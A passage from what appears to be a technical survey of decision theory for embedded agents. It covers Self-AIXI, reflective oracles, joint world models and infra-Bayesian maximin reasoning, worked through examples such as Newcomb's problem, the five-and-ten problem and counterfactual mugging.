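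Epsilon-exploration doesn't straightforwardly help. The robot can try out any belief it regards as a fixed point, but to try any other, it would have to hold a belief it considers false. Demski objects to his own theory on the grounds that exploration therefore can't confirm a fixed point the agent doesn't already believe in, unless the agent breaks the first constraint.

One reply is that the agent can learn about a fixed point from the beliefs around it. Each experiment changes its estimate of b, which may make new beliefs look self-consistent and therefore testable. Another part of the reply is that no agent tests everything. If standing on one's hands under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes would create utopia, nobody will ever find out, and nobody counts this against a theory of rational choice. Demski accepts the comparison and thinks such limits may be unavoidable.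 But the banknote example is a poor comparison for a robot that never discovers it can switch on its own motor, because the robot needs its motor to do anything.

Attracting fixed points seem easier to learn. If the swimmer is 90% confident of diving, her actual chance of diving is about 97%, so experience tends to reward hypotheses that raised her confidence. Near the repelling point at 1/2, a confidence of 55% gives a chance of about 57%, so experience rewards hypotheses that push her confidence further from 1/2. An agent might therefore learn to use its attracting fixed points and miss the repelling ones. This is a serious limit because the attracting ones need not be good. A news network that forecasts bank runs may find that slightly more banks fail than it predicted, raise its next forecast, and so cause more runs, although accurate forecasts of calm were also possible.

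*Active inference*, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also treats action as a kind of prediction. On this account, a person raises her arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm, and her reflexes then move the arm until the prediction is true. The main difference from FixDT is that active inference biases predictions toward what the agent wants. This bias could turn good outcomes into attracting fixed points.

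Demski considers two ways of adding such a bias to FixDT and is satisfied with neither. Engineers could build the bias into the motor, which would shift the robot's probabilities toward better results before acting on them. But the motor would then need a ranking of the results, and it might as well make the whole decision. The robot could instead bias its own beliefs, but then they would no longer be accurate probabilities. Others may also correct for the bias. If the news network lowers all its forecasts by 10%, viewers who notice will raise them again.

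### What learning from rewards leads to

An agent can reach a ratifiable policy without having any beliefs about itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies *value-based* reinforcement learners, which estimate the future reward from each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. The environments in the paper respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. For example, a self-driving car that always drives cautiously may get cut off more often once other drivers know that it will give way.

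Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, in which every action the policy ever takes is optimal given that policy. This holds for every state that the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem has two assumptions:

- The probability that the learner takes an action it rates as best, or very nearly best, approaches 1.
- If its policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy.

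Standard methods that store a separate estimate for each action meet the second condition if the learner never stops exploring, adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate, and faces an environment that responds continuously to its policy. The proof idea is that if some other action were better under the final policy, its estimate would eventually be higher, and the learner would move away from that policy.

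A ratifiable policy can be bad. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with 10 with a probability equal to the learner's probability of one-boxing, and the other box holds 5. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. But under any fixed policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so the learner can't converge to always one-boxing. This result requires that the predictor can't foresee exploratory actions, as in Garrabrant's example with the $100 bonus. However, a learner that stops exploring can keep one-boxing, because it never collects enough evidence about two-boxing.

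The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy will converge. In Death in Damascus without the travel penalty, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to pick each city half the time. A learner that takes its top-rated action except when exploring, and explores less and less over time, never gives the two cities equal probability, so it can't converge to that policy. A *softmax* learner, which makes actions more probable the higher it rates them, sometimes can. Bell and colleagues tested one in a version where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0, so that the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learner converged reliably as long as its randomness decreased slowly enough.

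Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which this kind of learner almost surely never converges, although a ratifiable policy exists. Rock-paper-scissors may be another such problem if the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and a loss lowers the reward ten times as much as a win raises it. In five runs, a learner that always explored 1% of the time kept switching its favorite move, in cycles that grew longer and longer. They suggest that a learner might avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions, but leave open how practical that would be.

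## Bayesian agents that learn their own policy

The value-based learners in the last section estimate how much reward each action brings, but they have no beliefs about what they will do next. A Bayesian agent can treat its own policy as one more unknown. It starts with several hypotheses about how it acts and updates their probabilities as it observes its own actions. Most work on this idea starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and that doesn't model itself.

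AIXI considers, roughly speaking, every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each environment ν a starting weight w(ν) of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so simple environments get more weight. Each observation shifts weight toward the environments that predicted it. The weighted mixture of these environments, called ξ, is AIXI's world model. AIXI searches through every possible plan, where a plan specifies what to do after every possible observation, and takes the first step of the one with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out this search, so AIXI serves as a standard of comparison rather than a design that could be built.

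AIXI plans its future actions, so it never has to predict them. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, remarks that for AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction. He illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot built like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. It resembles the naive chooser, who always assumes that she'll follow her plan.

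### Predicting oneself instead of planning

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behavior instead of searching through plans. Practical systems such as MuZero do something similar. They search a few moves ahead and train a network to predict which move the search will pick, so later searches start from better guesses.

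Self-AIXI has a set of candidate policies π with weights ω(π), alongside its weighted set of environments. After a history *h*, it predicts its own next action *a* with the mixture

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

Once it has acted, Bayes' rule gives each candidate policy a new weight:

ω(π | h, a) = ω(π | h) · π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

It values each action by the reward it expects if it takes that action now and ζ governs everything it does afterward:

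Q(h, a) = Σ_π Σ_ν ω(π | h) · w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν, h, a)

The last factor is the expected reward in environment ν from taking *a* and then following π. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest total. It optimizes only its current action and predicts its later ones.

Suppose an agent decides each day whether to work or rest, and has two candidate policies. The "diligent" one works with probability 0.9 and the "lazy" one with probability 0.3. The agent starts with equal weights and then works on two days in a row:

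| | Weight of "diligent" | Weight of "lazy" | ζ(work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 |
| After one day of work | 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.60 = 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 |
| After two days of work | 0.75 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.84 |

Now suppose the agent can accept a project that pays 1 if it works the next day and nothing if it rests, or decline and get 0.7. At the start the project is worth 0.60, so the agent declines. After one day of work it is worth 0.75, so the agent accepts. Professor Procrastinate could use his record of past reviews in the same way. (Wyeth points out that the original definition is inconsistent about whether the agent should first update ω on the action it is considering. That makes no difference here if both candidate policies are equally likely to accept.)

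Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of the two agents. The self-predicting one did better than the planning one in three environments and equally well in the other two.

### The agent's own policy has to be on the list

Neither candidate policy in the example is correct. If working has the highest value every day, the agent works every day, but even "diligent" gives working a probability of only 0.9. As the agent keeps working, the weight of "diligent" approaches 1, so ζ(work) approaches 0.9 but never exceeds it. If declining the project were worth 0.95 instead of 0.7, the agent would always decline a project that it would always have finished.

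This couldn't go on if the prior contained a *grain of truth*, meaning that the true process, including the agent's own policy, had positive prior probability. If the true process has prior weight *w*, the Bayesian mixture's total expected loss over all time exceeds that of a predictor that knows the truth by at most log(1/*w*). With a prior weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the agent runs.

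A self-modeling agent can't easily meet this condition, because its policy depends on ζ, which depends on the list of candidates. Adding the agent's policy to the list changes ζ, which may change the policy to one that isn't on the list. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied the same difficulty in repeated games in 1993. Each player needs hypotheses that include the other's best strategy, and that strategy depends on the other's hypotheses about the first player. They proved that Bayesian players who meet the condition eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. Others later proved several results about how hard the condition is to meet. Catt and colleagues required Self-AIXI's policy to be on its list but left constructing such a list for later. AIXI has a version of the problem too. Its own behavior is harder to compute than any environment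 it considers, so none of its hypotheses can contain another AIXI.

The solution uses *reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. Given a program and a number *q*, it reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *q*. It must be right unless the probability is exactly *q*, in which case it may answer at random.

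That exception makes the device possible. Suppose a program, like Lloyd's decider, queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But the oracle can answer yes half the time, which makes the program output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where both answers are allowed. A logical inductor avoids a similar paradox by assigning the paradoxical sentence a probability close to the threshold.

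*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a reflective oracle to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and a best strategy for every reasonable prior over the class. An agent can choose between two actions by querying the oracle about which has the higher expected reward, and in a tie the oracle may pick at random. The agent is therefore a program that uses the oracle, so it belongs to the class it reasons about. This construction gives a self-predicting agent consistent beliefs about its own policy, which Self-AIXI lacked. Wyeth and colleagues also prove that Bayesian players with such beliefs approach a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. For unknown games, they prove this for players that use *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing a hypothesis at random from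 their current beliefs and acting on it for a time.

The auction-based agent of Oesterheld and colleagues needed more computing power than its hypotheses, whereas an agent with a reflective oracle has the same level of computing power as its hypotheses. Some reflective oracles are also *limit-computable*, which means that an ordinary program can make a series of guesses that settle on the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell at any given moment how close the guesses are. Such an agent is still far from a practical machine. Wyeth has come to doubt that the theory of AIXI can directly explain how an agent with limited computing power should think.

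### Sink or swim

Once its own policy is on the list, Self-AIXI learns to predict what it does, but this doesn't guarantee that it acts well. Catt and colleagues argued that its performance converges to AIXI's. At first the agent looks one step ahead. Its self-model then learns to predict these one-step choices, so looking one step beyond them amounts to looking two steps ahead. Once the self-model has learned to predict the two-step choices, the agent is in effect looking three steps ahead, and so on.

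Their proof needs an assumption they call *sensible off-policy*. It limits the gap between the best reward the agent could still get and the reward it expects given how it predicts it will act. After the action that makes this gap largest, the gap must on average be less than 1/γ times what it is after the agent's usual actions, where γ is the discount factor for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, it can be at most about 11% larger. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this assumption holds except in exotic cases.

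Wyeth objects that the assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. His counterexample, which he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor, is about an agent that wants to get from one island to another. Say arriving is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. The agent is an excellent swimmer and would swim if it were in the water, because swimming would then have the highest value. But it has never been in the water, and its self-model gives only a 40% chance that it would swim instead of letting itself sink. It therefore values jumping in at 0.4 and stays.

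This is a spurious counterfactual in which the agent is wrong about itself, not about the sea. Including the right policy among the agent's hypotheses doesn't help, because policies under which it would swim and policies under which it would sink may predict the same behavior on land. As long as the agent stays out of the water, it gets no evidence about which of them it follows.

AIXI would jump, because it would plan to swim and assume that it would follow the plan. An agent that looked two steps ahead would also jump. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents can do without the assumption if they look further and further ahead as time passes, and show that the assumption fails for a universal mixture like the one AIXI uses. But an agent that plans more of its future steps also assumes that it will control more of them, which was the robot's mistake at the nuclear site. Wyeth suspects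 that this tradeoff is unavoidable. To allow for malfunctions, an agent has to be willing to doubt itself, and it may then never find out that it can swim.

A different repair is to make the agent explore. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, agree that the original proof used unjustified assumptions, and they analyze a version of Self-AIXI that takes a random action with small probability τ. They prove that for any ε > 0, if τ is small enough, the agent's expected future reward eventually stays within ε of the best achievable. This result requires a grain of truth but not the disputed assumption.

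The proof relies on the agent trying every short sequence of actions now and then. With two actions and τ at 2%, each action has a probability of at least 1%, so any sequence of three actions has a probability of at least one in a million. The agent's predictions become accurate on average over what it actually does, so they can't stay badly wrong about a sequence that it always has at least some fixed chance of carrying out. Discounting makes rewards beyond a certain number of steps negligible, so longer sequences hardly matter.

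The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with the best it can still do from its current situation. A drowned agent meets the standard, since nothing it could do would make any difference. An agent that explores on the shore also explores in the water, where a random action may make it sink. Partly for this reason, Catt and colleagues avoided a closely related standard, citing a proof that agents that meet it are certain to die.

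Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI, has no explicit model of its policy or its environment. It instead learns to directly predict how much reward will follow each action, and it meets the same standard. It still has a grain-of-truth problem, because the reward that follows an action depends on what AIQI does next, which depends on its own predictions. An agent can therefore face the difficulties of self-prediction even if no part of it is a self-model.

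### One model for actions and observations

Self-AIXI's actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its observations change only its beliefs about the environment. A *joint model*, such as the mixture of universes described earlier, uses a single distribution ξ for both. When the agent considers an action, each hypothesis ν gets a new weight:

w(ν | h, a) = w(ν | h) · ν(a | h) / ξ(a | h)

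The act is therefore evidence about the world even before any consequence has appeared.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies a universal mixture to the whole history, including the agent's own actions, and then plans as AIXI does. They show that its model can fail to learn a very simple environment in which each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some infinite sequences of actions, the model never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match, and the probability it gives to the whole run of matching observations shrinks to zero. AIXI's own mixture avoids this problem because it takes the actions as given and includes the copying environment among its hypotheses. The probability it gives to the matching observations therefore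 never falls below some fixed positive number.

In the joint model, a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well even if it is wrong about the observations, so an unlucky sequence of actions can favor the wrong hypotheses. No program could generate such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. They considered the worst case because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Its own behavior therefore has no grain of truth, and there is no guarantee that its actions won't harm its learning.

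They also found a partial remedy. Some of the hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 at every step lets the joint model learn any deterministic environment that a program can compute, whatever the agent does. It is an open question whether something similar works for environments with randomness.

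With a reflective oracle, the agent's hypotheses again include its own policy, and the usual convergence results apply. Wyeth finds that the choice between one joint model and two separate ones then makes surprisingly little difference. The probabilities the two approaches assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. An agent with separate models can roughly learn that its actions and its world are connected, and an agent with a joint model can learn that they aren't.

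Evidence eventually outweighs a constant factor for events the agent keeps observing. But the agent gets no evidence about an action it never takes, so the factor can still determine whether the agent expects a good or bad result from it. Wyeth ran into this problem when he tried to prove that an agent does nearly as well as possible if it is nearly certain that it will keep choosing the action with the highest estimated value. He later marked the proof as broken because the agent might underestimate actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

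### Universes that contain copies

Meulemans and colleagues base a theory of embedded agents on joint models whose hypotheses are universes. They prove that if the true universe has positive prior probability, the agent's predictions of both its own actions and its observations converge to the truth.

In this theorem, the "true universe" includes the agent's policy. That policy depends on the agent's prior, so a designer who changes the prior also changes the universe that the agent has to learn about, which makes the condition hard to meet. The framework, Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (MUPI), meets it either with reflective oracles or with a new construction, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can consult the predictor itself.

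These agents differ from earlier Bayesian agents mainly in their prior. A universe in which two agents run the same program takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one in which they run unrelated programs of similar size. A prior that favors simplicity therefore gives extra weight to universes in which other agents resemble the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a universal prior always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. If the policy and environment are instead independent under the prior, the embedded agent acts exactly like an ordinary one.

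They apply this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each agent cares only about the current round, so every round is in effect a one-shot game. The payoffs are the same as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from a pool of possible policies.

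Let *c* be the agent's current probability that it faces a copy. Against a copy, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better by 1. Against an independent player, defecting is better by 1 whatever that player does. The agent therefore cooperates when *c* is above 1/2.

If α is below 1/2, both agents begin by defecting, and the matching moves are evidence that they are copies. Let m_k be the probability that a policy from the pool defects in all of the first *k* rounds against a player who also defects. If the players are copies, a single draw from the pool explains both players' moves, which has probability m_k. If they are independent, it takes two such draws, with probability m_k². Bayes' rule then gives

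c = α / (α + (1 − α) · m_k)

Suppose α is 20%, and that m_k falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over the first three rounds:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m_k | Probability of facing a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 45% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 56% | Cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both agents cooperate. Suppose instead that α is only 5% and that 10% of the policies in the pool would keep defecting forever. *c* never rises above 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 34%. Neither agent becomes convinced that it is playing its twin, even though they learn to predict each other's moves perfectly, so both defect forever and get 1 per round instead of 2.

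Meulemans and colleagues call both results *subjective embedded equilibria*, meaning that each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens. They prove that, in repeated games, embedded agents approach such an equilibrium if they have a grain of truth and their models give every history and action positive probability. This is weaker than convergence to a Nash equilibrium, because beliefs about what doesn't happen can be almost anything.

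An ordinary agent can also cooperate if it gives enough weight to the possibility that its environment copies its moves. That belief is causally wrong, since the other player chooses without seeing its move. Meulemans and colleagues think their agent's belief is easier to justify because it follows naturally from a preference for simplicity, while the copying environment looks like a special addition. Even so, the two agents may act identically, and whether either cooperates depends on its prior.

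### What an untaken action implies

In a single round between two agents that are certain to cooperate, defection has probability zero, so a conditional probability given defection is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues first consider a model that is slightly less certain. It gives probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. Then

P(other defects | I defect) = ε / ε = 1

This holds for every positive ε, so they keep the value 1 when ε shrinks to zero. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating 2, so each agent cooperates, and nothing it observes contradicts its beliefs. Filling in undefined conditional probabilities from the limit of less certain models is called *conditional completion*.

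The general version mixes the true universe *v* with a second distribution *q* that gives every action positive probability:

p = (1 − ε) · v + ε · q

As ε shrinks to zero, the predictions for any action that *v* allows come from *v* alone. For an action that *v* rules out, only *q* contributes, so the ε cancels, as it did above, and the prediction is q(outcome | action). Meulemans and colleagues interpret this as an inference. When an agent considers an action it would never take, it concludes that it must be in a different universe from the true one and uses *q* to work out what that universe is like. In what they call an *embedded equilibrium*, all the agents share one *q*, which describes how their policies are related and comes from nature or from a designer.

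This answers Drescher's question about which belief an agent should give up when it supposes it will do something it won't. The agent gives up its belief about which universe it is in. Whether this helps with the five-and-ten problem depends on *q*.

Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the $5, so that *v* contains no information about taking the $10, and *q* includes two kinds of universe in which the agent takes the $10. In one, the agent works properly and gains $10. In the other, it is damaged and pays $20 for repairs, so it loses $10 overall. If *q* makes the first kind four times as likely, taking the $10 is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. This is more than $5, so always taking the $5 isn't an equilibrium. If *q* makes the second kind four times as likely, taking the $10 is worth −6, and the agent takes the $5 forever. In both cases the agent is right about everything it observes.

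Requiring every action to have nonzero probability doesn't solve this. After the agent has taken the $5 many times, the only remaining hypothesis under which it would take the $10 may be that everything in the universe happens at random. If the payoff under that hypothesis is equally likely to be $0, $5 or $10, the agent expects to get $5 from taking the $10 bill, an estimate that is well defined but unrelated to the bill's actual value.

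Meulemans and colleagues prove that when an agent also has to learn its payoffs, any deterministic policies in any environment form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs, so the equilibrium condition rules out little. For instance, an agent that wrongly believes any departure from its habits would be a catastrophe never departs from them, so it never discovers its mistake. Ordinary Bayesian agents have this problem too, and embeddedness doesn't remove it. An agent that knows its payoffs in advance can't be wrong about what a bill is worth, but it can still be wrong about how other players would respond.

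The framework improves on the proof-searching agent in one respect. Löb's theorem forces that agent to accept the bad estimate, while an embedded Bayesian agent accepts it only if its prior favors it. A preference for simplicity probably helps, since a universe where the agent gets the face value of whichever bill it takes needs no special rule for the $10. But this doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. An agent that never takes the $10 gets no evidence about what taking it would yield, so its prior has to be right about that from the start.

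It is also hard to say in general what the right prior would be. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent does well to assume that its copy defects in universes where it defects. With the two bills, it does badly if it assumes that it is damaged in universes where it takes the $10. Both assumptions treat the act as a sign of something it doesn't cause, and the formula gives no reason to accept one and reject the other.

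Meulemans and colleagues conclude that such agents need robust exploration and suggest adapting Thompson sampling to them. Exploration would correct a wrong estimate of the $10. But if two copies explore independently, it could also end their cooperation, as it did against the opponent that tried to predict and imitate the agent.

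## Worst-case reasoning about one's own policy

The Bayesian agents in the last section need a prior that includes their own policy, and the constructions that provide one rely on imaginary oracles or similar devices. *Infra-Bayesianism* does not require such a prior. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the theory with Alex Appel, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that it is meant for agents whose world, like Emmy's, is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully.

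Kosoy's answer is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an infinite sequence of bits. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for all of them, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be that every even-numbered bit is 0, leaving the rest unspecified. Formally, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0.

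An agent has *Knightian uncertainty* when it describes what it doesn't know with a set of probability distributions and puts no weights on them. For a single event, the set might contain every probability from 0.3 to 0.45. The agent still has a prior over its hypotheses and learns which of them fit, but it assigns no weights within each hypothesis.

### Choosing for the worst case

Without weights, the agent can't average over the environments that a hypothesis allows. It uses the *maximin* rule instead:

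π* = argmax_π min_{e ∈ E} V(π, e)

Here E is the set of environments and V(π, e) is the expected utility of following policy π in environment e. For each policy, the agent finds the environment where that policy does worst. It then picks the policy whose worst-case expected utility is highest.

In an example from Kosoy and Appel, the agent sees a fair coin land and then calls out "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

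- In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

| Policy | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The other two policies have worst cases of 0.25 and 0, so the agent always calls "tails". A Bayesian who thought Copy was the more likely environment would call the side that came up. An agent that could randomize would do better than either in the worst case. By calling "tails" three times in four when it sees heads, it would get 0.625 in both environments. Kosoy and Appel leave out randomized policies because they don't want to assume a source of randomness that nothing else in the world can read or influence.

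Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, calling "heads" earns 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while calling "tails" earns 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. Both calls have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To avoid this, it has to include what it would have earned had the coin landed tails. With each side of the coin weighted by one half, this adds 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is then 0.25 for calling "heads" and 0.5 for calling "tails", as before.

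Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent that updates this way agrees with its original ranking of policies. It therefore avoids the conflict procrastinators have between their earlier and later selves, though its preferences never changed. To update correctly, the agent has to know what it would have done in situations that didn't arise.

### One environment for every guess

An ordinary environment responds to what the agent does, while a predictor responds to the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel represent a predictor using only ordinary environments:

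1. They write one environment for each policy the agent might have. In that environment, the predictor has guessed that policy and acted on the guess.
2. If the agent ever does something that contradicts the guess, it gets unlimited reward, which they call *Nirvana*.
3. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of these environments it is in, and chooses its policy by the maximin rule.

For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, this gives two environments:

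| | Predictor guessed one-boxing | Predictor guessed two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent one-boxes. Without the unlimited rewards, the worst case would be an empty box for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the same rule would favor two-boxing.

Kosoy points out that the agent's belief in unlimited rewards never conflicts with experience, since a perfect predictor never guesses wrong. She also describes a later version without the rewards, in which a wrong guess leads to an empty set of possible outcomes. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the unlimited reward marks a situation as impossible. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works this version out with losses instead of rewards. When the agent contradicts the guess, the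 model stops and no further loss follows, so an adversary who wants the loss to be large gains nothing from a wrong guess.

The imagined adversary, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, is only a way to picture the "min" in the formula. Murphy chooses among guesses about the agent's policy and can't change what the agent does. The agent assumes it will carry out whatever policy it picks, unlike a sophisticated procrastinator, who might expect their later self to act against them. The agent is uncertain instead about what the predictor has guessed.

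### Is this only evidential decision theory?

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, an informal introduction, objected that an infra-Bayesian agent acts exactly like an evidential decision theorist who assigns zero probability to wrong predictions. The reply was that this is true in Newcomb's problem. But the two agents act differently when they learn something before acting, because the infra-Bayesian agent chooses a whole policy in advance.

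In *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying brings it nothing, so agents that follow evidential or causal decision theory refuse. But a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. The adversary has to guess the agent's policy correctly, because a wrong guess would be revealed whenever the coin landed heads. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore pays.

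*Formalizing Newcombian problems* also covers a blackmail problem in which the agent's house has a 1% chance of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent sends a letter only if there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, which costs $10,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990.

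| Problem | Evidential | Causal | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-boxes | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Termite blackmail | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |

### The value of an action not taken

The maximin rule never uses the probability of a policy, so it avoids the division by zero that can arise when agents condition on their actions. Each policy is an input to V(π, e), much as button presses are inputs to Alexei's video game, so the agent can be certain of taking the $10 and still assign a definite value to taking the $5. If its hypothesis is that each bill pays its face value, it compares 5 with 10 and takes the $10. The agent doesn't act on proofs about its own choice, so the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't apply either.

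This removes the spurious counterfactuals caused by an agent's certainty about its own action, but a mistaken or vague hypothesis can still produce them. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that their solutions to such puzzles assume the agent already has the right hypothesis.

Suppose an agent assigns 40% probability to the hypothesis that the $10 bill always pays $10, and 60% to the hypothesis that it could pay anything from nothing to $10 each time. The agent knows that the $5 bill pays $5. For a single choice, using the worst case under each hypothesis, the $10 bill is worth 0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $0 = $4, so the agent takes the $5 bill and learns nothing about the $10 bill.

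If the agent is choosing a policy for *n* rounds, it can try the $10 bill and go back to the $5 for good if the $10 bill ever pays less than $10. The worst case under the vague hypothesis is that it gets nothing in the first round, so this policy is worth

0.4 × 10*n* + 0.6 × 5(*n* − 1) = 7*n* − 3

Always taking the $5 is worth 5*n*, so trying the $10 is better whenever there are at least two rounds. The agent explores without taking random actions, because the possible gain outweighs the loss. But if one bad result could ruin every later round, the same calculation might lead it never to try the $10.

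Kosoy says that learning guarantees usually assume the agent can't irreversibly harm itself. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory*, a critical review of the mathematics, concludes that the general guarantees researchers can currently prove for infra-Bayesian learners are "pretty weak", though it says the theory is plausibly a step forward.

### Guesses that the agent can't prove wrong

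The Nirvana construction works only if the agent has some chance of contradicting a wrong prediction of its actions. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in one of them only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would do so ought to get the million. But the adversary can pick the environment in which the predictor expects the agent to take both. The box is then empty, so the agent never has the chance to contradict the prediction and never reaches Nirvana.

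Under the maximin rule, every policy that takes both boxes when the million is missing has a worst case of $1,000, whatever it does when the million is there. So the agent is indifferent about what to do when it sees the million, even though that choice determines whether it gets the million. If the predictor's decision instead depends on what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, the method works, because an agent that one-boxes there would contradict a wrong prediction as soon as it saw the empty box.

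Kosoy and Appel call the missing condition *pseudocausality*. Roughly, what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. Kosoy suggests this might be a reasonable test of whether a decision problem is fair, but she isn't sure.

The condition holds again if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake. With an unlimited reward, any chance of a mistake is enough. A finite reward may not be. Suppose a predictor that expects two-boxing still fills the box 1% of the time, and the agent would one-box on seeing it full and two-box on seeing it empty. A wrong guess then gives the agent $1,000 with probability 99% and the Nirvana reward R with probability 1%. The adversary prefers the right guess, which gives the agent $1,000,000, only if

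0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × R > 1,000,000

R therefore has to be about $100 million. If the mistake happened only 0.1% of the time, R would have to be about $1 billion. If the reward also came 50 periods later and the agent discounted each period by 10%, R would have to be almost 200 times larger again.

Unlimited rewards avoid these calculations, but they make all randomized policies look infinitely good, because an agent that randomizes has some chance of contradicting any guess that it will follow a fixed plan. Kosoy and Appel also have to assume that choices in the very distant future have little effect on what happens now. Their theory covers a predictor that fills the box if it expects one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires one-boxing forever.

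*Formalizing Newcombian problems* shows that, in the version that treats wrong guesses as contradictions, the agent comes to favor one-boxing on a full box when there are enough rounds, but has no reason to in a single round. If the predictor makes its mistake 1% of the time, a wrong guess has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

An agent could also add the noise itself by sometimes acting at random, or its designers could assign infinitely small probabilities to impossible events. Kosoy considers both fixes a little hacky.

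### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

A person who planned for the worst possible world would do very little, since she might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds whatever she did. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent doesn't apply the maximin rule to everything at once. It has a weight w(h) for each hypothesis h, and it values a policy at

Σ_h w(h) · min_{e ∈ h} V(π, e)

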